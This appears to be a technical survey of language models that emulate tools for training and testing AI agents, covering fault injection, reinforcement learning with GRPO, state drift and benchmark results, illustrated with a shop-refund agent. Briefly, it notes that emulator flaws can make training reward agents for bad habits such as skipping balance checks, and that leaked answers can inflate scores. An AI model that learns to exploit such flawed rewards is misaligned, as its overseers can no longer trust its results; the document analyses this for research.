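# Language models as tool emulators that generate faults for training agents

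## Agents, tools and the model that stands in for them

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, acts on some of that text. The model writes a tool's name and a set of arguments, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. A tool can be any software with a name, a description and a list of parameters, such as a search engine, a calendar or a shop's payment service. A tool emulator is a second language model that writes the response a tool would have returned, so developers can train and test agents without running the real tool. An emulator can write an error message or a wrong figure as easily as a correct one, so developers can also use it to train agents on tool failures.

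### The loop of call and response

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop and has three tools. `get_order` takes an order number and returns what the customer paid. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and pays that amount into the customer's store account. `get_balance` returns the balance of that account. A customer has sent back a kettle, order 8841, and wants her 48 dollars refunded.

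In a clean run, the agent calls `get_order(8841)` and receives a record with the amount paid, 48.00. It calls `get_balance` and receives 12.00. It then calls `issue_refund(8841, 48.00)`, receives a confirmation, and checks the balance again, which is now 60.00. The agent tells the customer that the money has arrived. That message contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) formalize the loop in *CM2*, a method for training tool-using agents. At each step, the agent uses a history $h$ of all earlier requests, calls and responses to produce an action $a$. If $a$ is a tool call, the tool returns a response $r = T(a)$, which the harness appends to the history before the next action. The agent's only information about this order therefore comes from the customer's message and the responses from `get_order` and `get_balance`. Its errors can have effects outside the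 conversation because, as Kraishan (2026) points out in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, an agent books, transfers, writes and deletes.

### The trouble with live tools

Much of the training of such agents uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and training makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely. This takes many tool calls. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) gives an example of 16 attempts at one task with about ten calls each, or about 160 calls. At that rate, one pass over the 2,400 tasks that *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites as an economical training set would take about 384,000 calls. Each call adds a delay and, on a paid service, a fee. *GTM* (2025) judges training with millions of calls economically infeasible for the more expensive tools.

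Live services also change and disappear. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) re-tested ToolBench, a benchmark built on a large collection of online APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), and found that only 44.4% of calls still succeeded. Agents re-run on it scored below the published results. That is one collection in 2024, and a well-maintained commercial service is presumably more reliable, but even a service that never goes down can disrupt training when its data changes. Lu and colleagues give the examples of weather and stock prices, where the correct answer to a task stops matching the stored one. Services also limit how often a client may call, and training repeats the same calls many times.

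The tools that matter most are the hardest to get. According to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), public APIs tend to be simple and read-only, while complex services add deployment and authentication overhead. A shop would not give a half-trained model access to `issue_refund`, since sixteen practice attempts could mean sixteen real payments. *Gecko* (2026), which lets an agent rehearse its calls in simulation first, also notes the cost and side effects of trial and error on real tools.

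### Logs, programs and emulators

Developers replace live tools with replayed logs, executable environments or tool emulators. The choice matters most when the agent makes a call nobody foresaw. For example, it might call `issue_refund(8841, 20.00)` to issue a partial refund and then ask for the balance.

A replayed log stores past calls with their responses and looks up each new call. *MTA-Agent* (2026), for instance, trains a search agent on a fixed cache covering five tools, including web search. The stored responses are real and are the same every time, but the log has no entry for the partial refund. Lu and colleagues measured how often calls lack a stored match, using 124,765 calls from a small model at various stages of training. Only 33.1% of the calls matched a stored call exactly. A language model judged another 18.4% to mean the same as a stored call and returned the stored response.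 It wrote new responses for 13.8%, based on similar stored ones, and rejected the remaining 34.7% with an error. Lu and colleagues defend the rejections by arguing that they built each task from a recorded solution, so calls far from the record are unlikely to be necessary. That is reasonable for looking things up, but an agent that finds another valid route gets an error that the real tool would not have returned.

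A second difficulty is that `get_balance` has to return 12.00 before the refund and 60.00 after it, though the call is identical. A log indexed by the call alone cannot return both values. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only tools that had no memory between calls and no user accounts. That filter would have excluded all three of the shop's tools.

An executable environment runs the tools as program code on top of a database or some other record. The code subtracts, adds and stores, so the partial refund goes through and the next balance is 32.00. It can compute the correct response to any call its programmers provided for, including combinations they never tried, but other calls fail. The final state of the database shows whether the agent did its job. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) says that programming a reliable set of tools takes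 substantial manual work. This is less of an obstacle now that language models write such environments too; *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) lists three systems that generate the code and the local databases automatically.

A tool emulator responds to every call, even when it has no data to answer from. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent asks for the profile of a customer about whom the emulator has no record. The emulator draws on reservation details from earlier in the conversation, makes up plausible data for the other fields, and returns a complete profile with an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. The profile is correctly formatted and consistent with the conversation, but the customer does not exist. For the partial refund, an emulator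 would very likely write a confirmation, but whether it would then give the balance as 32.00 depends on the model's arithmetic and on what remains in its input. The emulator may also respond differently to the same call in the same situation when the agent attempts the task again, a concern that *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* raises about training in particular.

Many systems combine emulation with recorded or live tool responses. Guo and colleagues check a cache first, then try the live API, and use an emulator only when both fail. Zhang and colleagues replay a recorded response when a call exactly matches an earlier one and emulate the rest, which lets them train with more than 5,000 tools that nobody had to build.

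Safety testing was an early use of tool emulation. In 2023, ToolEmu placed agents in a sandbox simulated by a language model. According to Zhang and colleagues, it showed that such a sandbox can bring out risky behaviour without any actual tool infrastructure. A year later, *StableToolBench* used an emulator to keep a benchmark stable, and by the end of 2025 Li and colleagues were using one for reinforcement learning.

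### The decision process in symbols

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard mathematical description of acting without a full view of the situation. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of disturbed tool calls, applies it to tool use as follows.

- The hidden state $s_t$ is everything that is true at step $t$: the shop's ledger, the actual code of each tool, whether the payment service is up, what the customer wants.
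- The observation $o_t$ is what reaches the agent, here the customer's message, the tool descriptions and the responses so far. An observation function $O(o_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of each observation in each state.
- The action $a_t$ is a tool call with its arguments.
- The transition $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state. A successful `issue_refund` moves the ledger from 12.00 to 60.00.
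- The reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ scores the action. For the refund, a simple rule pays 1 at the end if the ledger holds exactly one refund of 48.00 for order 8841, and 0 otherwise.

The agent is a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ with model weights $\theta$. It assigns a probability to each action based only on the history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, not on the state $s_t$.

An emulator changes this picture more than it may seem to. It takes the place of both the transition and the observation function with a single draw of text,

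$$o_{t+1} \sim E(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t),$$

where $d$ is the documentation of the tools. No ledger appears on the right-hand side. Unless developers add a state store, an explicit record of what is true in the emulated world, the customer's balance is whatever the text so far implies. The reward suffers as well, since there is no final ledger to inspect. Li and colleagues have the emulating model read the finished attempt and assign the 1 or the 0 itself.

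### Faults

A fault is a tool response or behaviour that departs from what the tool should do for a given call. An explicit fault is evident from the response itself. Zhou and colleagues test six kinds of explicit fault: timeouts, rate limits, authentication errors, server errors, malformed output, and errors saying that a parameter is no longer valid.

Suppose `issue_refund(8841, 48.00)` returns a timeout message, which doesn't show whether the money moved. If the balance is still 12.00, the refund never happened and the agent should try again. If it is 60.00, the refund went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a second call would pay the customer twice. The agent can tell these cases apart only by making another call. In this run it checks the balance, finds 12.00, repeats the refund and confirms 60.00, using six calls instead of four. Zhou and colleagues give full credit to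 an agent that simply retries with the correct tool. This is fair in their benchmark, because the harness intercepts the first call and the tool never runs, but retrying without checking is dangerous with payments.

A silent fault is a wrong or incomplete response that looks normal. Suppose `get_order(8841)` returns 38.00 instead of the correct 48.00. The agent refunds 38.00, which the tool accepts because partial refunds are legitimate. The balance rises from 12.00 to 50.00, as expected for that amount. Every check the agent ran in the clean run passes again, even though the refund is ten dollars too small.

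Real APIs sometimes report success while returning a result that does not fit the request. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly mistaken queries to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them did this at least once. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which in the worst case gave a count 691 times too large.

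Agents handle explicit faults much better than silent ones. Kraishan injected faults into an executable environment across 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of explicit cases and 58.8% of silent ones. The second figure overstates how well they detect silent faults, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had injected nothing. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents passed the bad value on to a later call in 42.2% of silent cases and never in explicit ones. Stronger models are also vulnerable. In a benchmark by Dip and colleagues, three frontier models without any safeguard gave wrong answers in 70.2% of runs with silent faults. However, no single response in that benchmark could have revealed the error, so the agent would have had to send extra queries to find it.

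A fault, explicit or silent, is recoverable if some sequence of allowed actions can still complete the task within the episode's limits. Kraishan's faults are recoverable by design because each occurs once and later calls behave normally. Under the same rule, a second `get_order` call in the example of the refund with the wrong amount would return 48.00. Dip and colleagues made their faults persist, so repeating a call returns the same wrong number and the agent can succeed only by another route. If `issue_refund` times out on every call until the episode ends, the fault is unrecoverable. The agent's best remaining action is then to tell the customer that it cannot complete the refund, but the simple reward above gives 0 for doing so.

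### Learning from a group of attempts

Whether a fault is recoverable matters all the more because of the way these agents learn. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task and receives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then scores each attempt against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

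$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$. Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative advantage. Suppose eight attempts at the refund all receive the wrong amount, and two of them call `get_order` again and pay 48.00. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successes get an advantage of about 1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. Training therefore makes a second call to `get_order` more likely.

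If all eight attempts pay 38.00, every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, shows that all advantages then vanish and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient, the direction in which the rewards would move the weights. GRPO also has a term that holds the model near its starting point, and this still acts but carries no information about the task. One of the eight attempts may have come close to asking again, but the algorithm has no better attempt to compare the rest with. A group in which every attempt succeeds also contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

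The comparison also assumes that the attempts faced the same difficulty. If an emulator returns 38.00 to six attempts and 48.00 to the other two, the advantage of those two comes from luck, and training reinforces whatever they happened to do.

Empty groups are common. For reasoning questions with checkable answers, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that, with 16 attempts per question, every attempt failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. For tool calls, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of tasks produced any difference in reward with models of three and four billion parameters. Much of that waste came from tasks where every attempt succeeded. Over most of the training, the probability that every attempt at such a task would succeed again in the next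 round was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for longer ones. Adding a fault can make such a task informative again, as long as some attempts still succeed.

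## How a language model produces a tool response

### One call, step by step

When the refund agent calls `get_order(8841)` in an emulated shop, there is no order to look up. The harness instead builds a prompt for the emulator from four pieces of text:

- the description $d$ of the tool, with its parameters and the schema of its output (say, an order number and a field `paid` that holds a number);
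- the call $a$ with its arguments;
- the history $h$, which includes the customer's request and so contains the task;
- a fault instruction $z$, which is empty on a clean call.

From this prompt the emulator samples a response $o$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$o \sim p_\phi(o \mid d, a, h, z) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_\phi(o_j \mid o_{<j}, d, a, h, z),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the emulator's weights and $m$ for the number of tokens. A temperature setting determines how far the sampling strays from the likeliest token. Near 0 the emulator writes almost the same response every time, and at 1.0 it follows its learned probabilities.

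The harness can check the response against the schema before passing it to the agent. Is it valid JSON, and is `paid` present and a number? If not, the harness discards the response and samples again. Let $v(o)$ be 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. Leaving out the conditions for brevity, sampling until something passes changes the distribution to

$$p(o \mid v(o)=1) = \frac{p_\phi(o)\,v(o)}{\sum_{o'} p_\phi(o')\,v(o')}.$$

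Suppose the emulator writes the right record 90% of the time, broken JSON 8% of the time, and a well-formed record with a wrong amount 2% of the time. The check catches all the broken JSON but misses the wrong amounts, so the agent receives the right record 97.8% of the time and a wrong amount 2.2% of the time. At that rate, about a fifth of ten-call attempts would contain at least one wrong value that the emulator wasn't told to produce.

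On the clean call, the emulator should return 48.00, but it can find that number only in the customer's message, where she asks for 48 dollars. The tool is supposed to check what she actually paid. If she had asked for 80 dollars, the emulator would probably have confirmed 80.00, and over many such tasks the agent would learn that looking up an order never changes what it should do. Developers can prevent this by adding the order record to the prompt, or an example conversation that contains it. The opening balance is less of a problem because any plausible figure works as long as later responses agree with it.

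Suppose $z$ is an instruction to report an amount ten dollars too low in the normal format. The emulator writes 38.00, the response passes the check, and the agent receives a silent fault. If $z$ instead specifies malformed output, the check would discard the response the developer wanted, so the harness has to skip the check on that call.

When a call to `issue_refund` times out, a real payment service has either made the refund or not. In the emulated shop, the outcome is undetermined until the agent requests the balance and the emulator writes 12.00 or 60.00, which implies whether the refund went through. Unless the emulator's instruction specifies the outcome, it can differ between two attempts at the same task.

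### Emulators that work from a prompt

A general-purpose language model can produce tool responses without extra training. For the reinforcement learning in their system Simia, Li and colleagues used OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini at temperature 1.0. Its prompt contained the tool specifications, the response format, the history and a sample transcript, and could be up to 60,000 tokens long.

For office tasks, o4-mini first had to check whether the agent's action was on the list of valid ones. If it was, o4-mini wrote a realistic result with a flag for success or failure. For customer service tasks, the prompt included a reference conversation. If that conversation contained a result related to the agent's call, o4-mini had to use it. Otherwise, it had to make up a reasonable one. o4-mini also wrote the customer's messages, using the same prompt.

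The office prompt has a slot for the task's own test data, and the customer-service prompt supplies a finished conversation to copy from. These prompts therefore only partly fit Li and colleagues' description of this as simulation without access to the actual test environment's data. Such material keeps the facts in the emulator's responses accurate, but it may also show the emulator the correct calls. This creates a risk of target leakage, where an emulated response gives away the correct action.

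Zhang and colleagues give their emulator less information. When no recorded response matches a call, the emulator receives the tool's schema, the arguments, and example calls and responses from the task's source dialogue. The prompt has no separate section for the agent's earlier actions in the current attempt, so an emulated `get_balance` could easily leave out a refund the agent had just issued. The prompt's strict rules on tone require the emulator to act as a silent function, with minimal error messages and no hints about how to fix a call. The emulator writes a short analysis before the tool's result, in a separate field.

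*PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on long sequences of tool calls by recording which tools tend to follow one another in successful attempts. Its training environment can replay stored tool outputs from a database or generate outputs with a plug-in language model. A valid result adds 0.5 to the reward, and an error or timeout subtracts 0.5. This makes sense as long as errors come from bad calls, but if the emulator returned a timeout for a correct call, the agent would be penalized for something it did not cause. A developer who wanted to add faults to this environment would have to change the reward as well.

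Prompted emulators are easy to set up but can be expensive to run. Simia's reinforcement learning sends a request to a commercial model at every step of every attempt. Zhang and colleagues used a model with 30 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active for each token, both to emulate tools and to judge the agent's work. Their reinforcement learning took 64 GPUs for 680 hours, or about 43,500 GPU-hours. This total does not separate out the emulator's share.

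### An emulator trained for the job

The alternative is to fine-tune a small model once and use it for any tool that a prompt can describe. *GTM* does this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its training data covers more than 20,000 tools in 300 domains. A language model wrote many of the tool descriptions, and others came from two existing datasets. A language model also wrote sample calls and matching responses for each tool. Automatic checks then removed pairs with the wrong format, contradictory parameters, or a response that didn't fit the call. For longer exchanges, the pipeline grouped related tools and generated conversations in which the last call depended on earlier turns.

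No real tool ran during this process, so GTM learned to imitate tool responses written by another language model. GTM could learn a real API's quirk, such as silently ignoring a misnamed filter, only if that model's examples happened to include it.

The training data also includes errors. The pipeline took a valid call and introduced one of four mistakes: a value of the wrong type, a missing required parameter, a parameter that does not exist, or a value that makes no sense. It then generated a message explaining the mistake. A working tool should reject such calls, so these messages are not faults. They teach GTM to respond properly to an agent's errors, which is useful for training, but they include no examples of a tool failing on a correct call.

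Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, judged whether each response met every criterion for its type. The scores below are the percentages of responses that did.

| Emulator | Single call | Several turns | Faulty call | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no extra training | 90.3 | 53.0 | 40.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no extra training | 98.8 | 84.0 | 74.6 | 85.8 |
| GTM, 1.5B | 95.5 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 89.4 |

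GTM outscores the 14B model mainly because it handles faulty calls better, but it does slightly worse on single valid calls. The judge had no real responses to compare with, so these scores measure whether a response is well formed and plausible, not whether the real tool would have returned it.

GTM's main attraction is speed. It responds in 0.48 seconds on one GPU, against 0.92 seconds for the real search service in the experiments. A whole training step took 105 seconds with GTM and 661 seconds with the real service. The gap is much larger for a training step than for a single call, presumably because the service accepted only 40 requests a minute.

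GTM's training tools resemble only some of the tools that agents use. *GTM* compares them with more than 39,000 listings from a marketplace for MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to AI systems, and finds an overlap of just over 20%. Most marketplace tools without a counterpart in GTM are tied to particular platforms, such as Slack and GitHub, or manage servers and AI services.

### Results on real tools

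The most informative experiments train one copy of an agent on emulated tools and another on the real tools, then test both on the real tools. Li and colleagues and *GTM* together report five such comparisons. The OfficeBench and kernel scores are percentages, and the other scores run from 0 to 1.

| Emulator | Test | Before | Trained on emulated tools | Trained on real tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
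| o4-mini | OfficeBench, two applications | 57.8 | 64.7 | 60.8 |
| o4-mini | OfficeBench, three applications | 27.3 | 34.5 | 28.6 |
| GTM | Web search | 0.328 | 0.418 | 0.424 |
| GTM | Retrieval, a tool absent from GTM's training | 0.21 | 0.34, then collapse | 0.40 |
| GTM, fine-tuned again | GPU programs at least as fast as the native version | 0 | 5 | 8 |

OfficeBench tests agents on work across programs such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks with a single application and tested it on tasks that needed two or three. The agent trained on emulated tools did better than the one trained in the real environment. Li and colleagues attribute this to the error messages. The real environment returns short, fixed failure messages, whereas o4-mini, which emulated the tools, generated messages that described the problem. In one case the message pointed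 out a conflict with a lunch break, and the agent corrected itself.

That is plausible, but o4-mini also awarded the reward in the emulated runs, so the responses may not account for the whole difference. The lead, 64.7 against 60.8, is also small. Most of the published two-application scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test has about 51 tasks, so the lead would be two tasks.

In the search and retrieval experiments, GTM's prompt included the correct answer to each question. A real search engine doesn't have the answers, so the near tie on web search probably overstates how well GTM would do without them. Even with the answers, GTM could not replace the unfamiliar retrieval tool for a full training run. The agent, a Qwen2.5-3B model, reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, which *GTM* attributes to accumulated errors. Using GTM for the first 30 steps and the real tool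 for the other 70 brought the agent to 0.41, about the same as training on the real tool throughout, and saved about 15% of the time during the warm-up.

The GPU experiment used a version of GTM fine-tuned on real results from compiling and running code. It predicted with 91% accuracy whether a program would compile, and cut training time from 61,003 seconds to 5,518. The resulting agent performed somewhat worse than the one trained with the real compiler, but better than it had before training.

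Simia's largest gains come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example transcripts. GPT-5 or o4-mini wrote each transcript in one go, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning and calls, and the tool responses. This is emulation in a looser sense, since nothing responds to calls from the agent being trained.

Li and colleagues generated 90,000 conversations from about 5,000 existing ones about airlines and shops. They tested the agents on the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, where the tools are program code and only the customer is a language model. Qwen3-8B scored 23.8 before this training, 35.7 after training on the original conversations, and 49.3 after training on the generated ones. The larger Qwen2.5-32B rose from 36.9 to 58.9, above GPT-4o's 54.2. The original conversations cover the same two domains as the test, so these scores are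 weak evidence of how well the agents would handle unfamiliar tools.

Much of the benefit comes from having more transcripts. With 5,000 transcripts of each kind, models trained on the generated ones did better on τ²-Bench and about as well on the other benchmarks as models trained on the originals. The model used to generate the transcripts also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.2 on the retail tasks after training on 15,000 transcripts from GPT-5, and 28.7 after training on the same number from o4-mini. Reinforcement learning against the emulator then raised Qwen3-8B's score only slightly, from 49.3 to 51.0.

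Zhang and colleagues found larger gains from reinforcement learning. They started with an 8-billion-parameter base model, gave it a first round of supervised fine-tuning, and then compared further supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same 8,000 dialogues. None of the three benchmarks they used has a language model emulate the tools.

| Benchmark | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with emulated tools |
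|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| BFCL-V4, conversations of several turns | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 |

Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8B reasoning model on 5,000 dialogues that used the same tools as the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench. Its score on the telecom part, which the training did not cover, rose from 22.4 to 37.0. This is the best evidence in these studies that skills learned with emulated tools carry over to other tools. Their results show that reinforcement learning can succeed with emulated tools. However, they trained no agent on real tools for comparison, and they also introduced a new reward based on a checklist of yes-or-no questions, so it is unclear how much emulation reduced performance or how much it contributed to the gains.

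The scores in *PhGPO* compare training algorithms, since all the methods shared the same execution interface. With Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's method completed 20.3% of tasks on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool sequences, against 18.9% for the best competing method. GPT-4o judged whether each task was complete by reading the calls and the final tool outputs. The scores don't measure how much performance an agent loses when it moves from emulated tools to live ones.

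### How faults get in

Some faults are accidental, as when the emulator repeats an amount incorrectly, contradicts an earlier response or makes up a customer. Nobody has labelled these responses as wrong, so training can penalize the agent for relying on a bad record or reward it for a lucky guess.

When Zhang and colleagues assigned rewards to individual steps, the agent improved faster at first and then collapsed. Training was more stable with one reward for the whole attempt. They attribute the collapse to noise that step-level rewards amplify, though this noise comes from the judge as well as the emulator.

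Developers can also request faults in the instruction $z$ or design them into the tool. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a training recipe from Kuaishou, builds its simulated tools as either fixed rules or language-model agents. Its environments also respond realistically to errors such as invalid inputs and missing resources, so that the agent practises recovering from them.

The more limited prompts published by Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues include instructions to return an error when the agent's call is invalid, but none to make a correct call fail. The gains reported above therefore come from agents trained on emulators meant to behave properly, and are not evidence that deliberate faults help.

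An instruction gives the developer only loose control over the response. An emulator told to report an amount ten dollars too low may still write the correct amount, 48.00, or it may write 38.00 and add a remark that reveals the fault. The harness has a record of the fault it requested, but a person or program must read the response to check that the fault is there.

A separate rule gives exact control. The emulator writes a clean response $o$, and the harness changes it with probability $\rho$:

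$$o' = \begin{cases} g(o) & \text{with probability } \rho, \\ o & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the refund, $g$ subtracts 10 from `paid`. The harness can log both 48.00 and 38.00, so it has an exact record of where the fault is and what the response should have been. For a timeout, the harness can return the error without calling the emulator, similar to how Zhou and colleagues intercept calls in their benchmark.

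Rules are less suited to changing a response's content. If the record also lists the kettle at 48.00, changing `paid` alone leaves a mismatch that an attentive agent could notice. An emulator can rewrite the whole record to be consistent with the wrong amount. A developer can combine the two methods by using a rule to set the fault and its timing, and the emulator to word the response.

An altered response also affects later calls. If the agent calls `get_order(8841)` again to check the amount, the emulator will probably repeat 38.00 because that value is in the history. A fault that the developer meant to happen once would then persist, and the agent would learn nothing from the second call, even though checking was the right thing to do. To avoid this, the harness has to give the emulator the true amount separately from the history that the agent sees.

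## Keeping emulated tools consistent with a stored state

An emulator that works only from the conversation can also get facts wrong when nobody has asked for a fault. In the refund example, the risk is greatest at the second balance check. The agent has called `get_balance` and received 12.00, then issued the refund of 48.00 and received a confirmation. When it calls `get_balance` again, the emulator's input contains an identical call that returned 12.00. The correct response, 60.00, appears nowhere in that input, so the emulator has to add the refund to the old balance. If it repeats 12.00, it leaves out a refund it has already confirmed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) calls this state drift, in which the effects of earlier calls silently disappear because the emulator has no persistent memory.

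In such a short conversation, a capable model would probably get the sum right. It is more likely to return the old balance when many other calls separate the refund from the check, or when the refund is missing from its input. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in an environment called ToolEnv, whose emulator receives only a tool's documentation and the arguments of the current call. ToolEnv also caches the emulator's responses and reuses them for matching calls. If a match depends only on the call, `get_balance` would return 12.00 no matter how many refunds the agent had issued.

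If the emulator confirms a refund but then returns the old balance, it has introduced a silent fault that nobody designed or logged. The agent can't distinguish this from a false confirmation, so it may sensibly issue the refund again. Without a stored record of the account, there is no way to determine whether the agent paid the customer twice, and a model judging the transcript could defend either verdict. An agent that never checks the balance avoids the problem, so training could reward a bad habit.

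To keep an emulated tool's responses consistent, the developer can store a value such as an account balance in a database or JSON object outside the conversation and give the emulator the current value. Something must update that value whenever a call should change it, and the obvious candidate is the language model that writes the responses.

### How well language models update a state

Liu and colleagues tested this with tool environments from EnvScaler, a system that generates environments as program code. GPT-4o-mini acted as the agent for up to 30 steps in each of 191 environments, while the code recorded the state before and after every call. They selected 400 of the recorded calls, from 167 environments. For each call, the model under test receives the full state, the call and the tool's source code. It must write the tool's response and list every change to the state.

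The benchmark scores these two outputs separately. Let $s$ be the state before the call, $s'$ the true state after it, and $o$ the true response. The model predicts a response $\hat{o}$ and a list of changes $\hat{\Delta}$. Then

$$\text{Feedback Match} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{o} = o], \qquad \text{Config Match} = \mathbf{1}[\text{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta}) = s'].$$

Both measures require an exact match. Suppose `issue_refund` adds 48.00 to the balance, marks the order as refunded and adds a line to a ledger. A model that writes the right confirmation but omits the ledger line scores 1 on Feedback Match and 0 on Config Match.

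Liu and colleagues tested seven models with reasoning switched off: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Zhipu AI's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, MiniMax-M2.7, and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the range of their scores in percent. The last column is for a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task.

| Changes to the state | Calls | Feedback Match, seven models | Config Match, seven models | Config Match, trained 4B model |
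|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66–84 | 99–100 | 99 |
| 1–2 | 50 | 10–96 | 22–50 | 58 |
| 3–6 | 200 | 12.5–81.5 | 8.5–17.5 | 23.5 |
| 7–12 | 50 | 8–74 | 4–28 | 12 |

The models almost always left the state unchanged when nothing should change. Of the 300 calls that should change something, they got only 10 to 23% right. Their overall Config Match of 32.5 to 42.3% therefore overstates how well they update the state, since a program that always reported no change would score 25%.

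The agent cannot see many of these failures. For calls with three or more changes, Liu and colleagues say that 50 to 64% of four models' Config Match failures came with a correct response, but their scores imply a larger share. GLM-5 gave the correct response to 198 of these 250 calls but updated the state correctly for only 42, so at least 156 of its 208 failures (75%) came with a correct response. The minimums calculated the same way are 69% for GPT-5.4, 64% for DeepSeek and 61% for Gemini. An agent training against such an emulator would receive a normal confirmation and encounter the error only later, if at all.

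The models omitted new records most often. When a failed prediction with three or more changes should have added something to the state, they left it out in 68 to 79% of cases. In the shop example, the missing record would be the ledger line. Models also made up rules that were not in the code. When one call submitted three wildlife observations made more than eleven days apart, DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other, and three other models rejected valid latitudes.

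A state store has to do more than put the state in the emulator's prompt, because the model may not use it. In another case, the state listed a task as in progress, and the call tried to mark it as completed. DeepSeek returned an error saying that the task was already complete. Gemini's output cited an unmet dependency, and MiniMax's reported that the task could not be found.

### What the scores can and cannot support

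The benchmark itself causes some of the low scores. Many tools write the current time into the state, and no model could predict that value from the prompt. For example, Qwen identified all five fields changed by a call to verify a one-time password, but it failed because the time it gave was 34 seconds too late. For the six models that Liu and colleagues break down this way, timestamps appear in 23 to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Counting all of those failures as correct would still leave all six models below 42% on these calls. The task that DeepSeek refused to complete also needed a timestamp, so timestamps lower the scores for simpler calls as well.

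Feedback Match is sensitive to formatting. In the 20 calls that should fail, every model correctly left the state unchanged, but Claude matched only three of the 20 responses. It usually returned the error message without the surrounding fields, but in one case it reported success for a call that had failed. With only 20 calls, each one changes the score by five percentage points.

The groups with many changes are also small, and some of their calls are easier than one would expect from the count. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar makes ten changes, but all follow one pattern. To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues ran a second test with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. Config Match was 53 to 81% for one change, 22 to 39% for two and 1 to 6% for five, then rose to 6 to 24% for seven. DeepSeek scored 24% on calls with three changes in the original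 test and 0% in the new one. Scores still broadly decline as the number of changes grows, but the choice of tools clearly matters too.

Turning on reasoning raised Config Match on the state-changing calls from 10% to 19% for DeepSeek, but by at most 2.4 points for any other model. With reasoning on, the models scored between 19% and 24.7% on these calls, and the highest overall score was 43.5%.

A model trained for the task did somewhat better. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on 6,230 examples from environments outside the benchmark. It reached an overall Config Match of 45.3% and a Feedback Match of 79.5%. It beat the best large model without reasoning by twelve calls out of 400, and it also scored close to zero on calls with five or six changes. A version trained only on state-changing calls had a higher overall Config Match, 47.5%, but never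 wrote the correct response when a call failed or changed nothing.

Liu and colleagues also used the 4B model inside EnvScaler in place of much larger models. The number of generated environments that passed a quality filter rose from 191 to 204. This is weak evidence of better emulation because, as they acknowledge, the filter and the model's training data overlap.

None of these tests measures drift over a conversation, since every prompt starts from the correct state. If an emulator updates the state correctly with probability $q$ at each write, and nothing repairs its errors, the state is still correct after $n$ writes with probability $q^n$. At $q = 0.9$, that is 59% after five writes. An emulator without the source code or an explicit state has a harder task. But a wrong entry in the state does no harm in an attempt where it is never read or scored. The scores don't show how much these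 errors would harm training, but they are a good reason not to rely on a language model to update the state when code can do it.

### Who decides what in three hybrid systems

Several systems already divide the work between rules, records and language models.

| System | Whether a call is valid | Content of the response | State after the call | Deliberate faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gecko* | Rules for form, a model for meaning | A model | A model | None |
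| ToolEnv, from Yue and colleagues | Rules | A cache or a trained model | No store | Rules |
| Lu and colleagues | A comparison with recorded calls | Real output where possible, otherwise a model | Only tools without memory | None |

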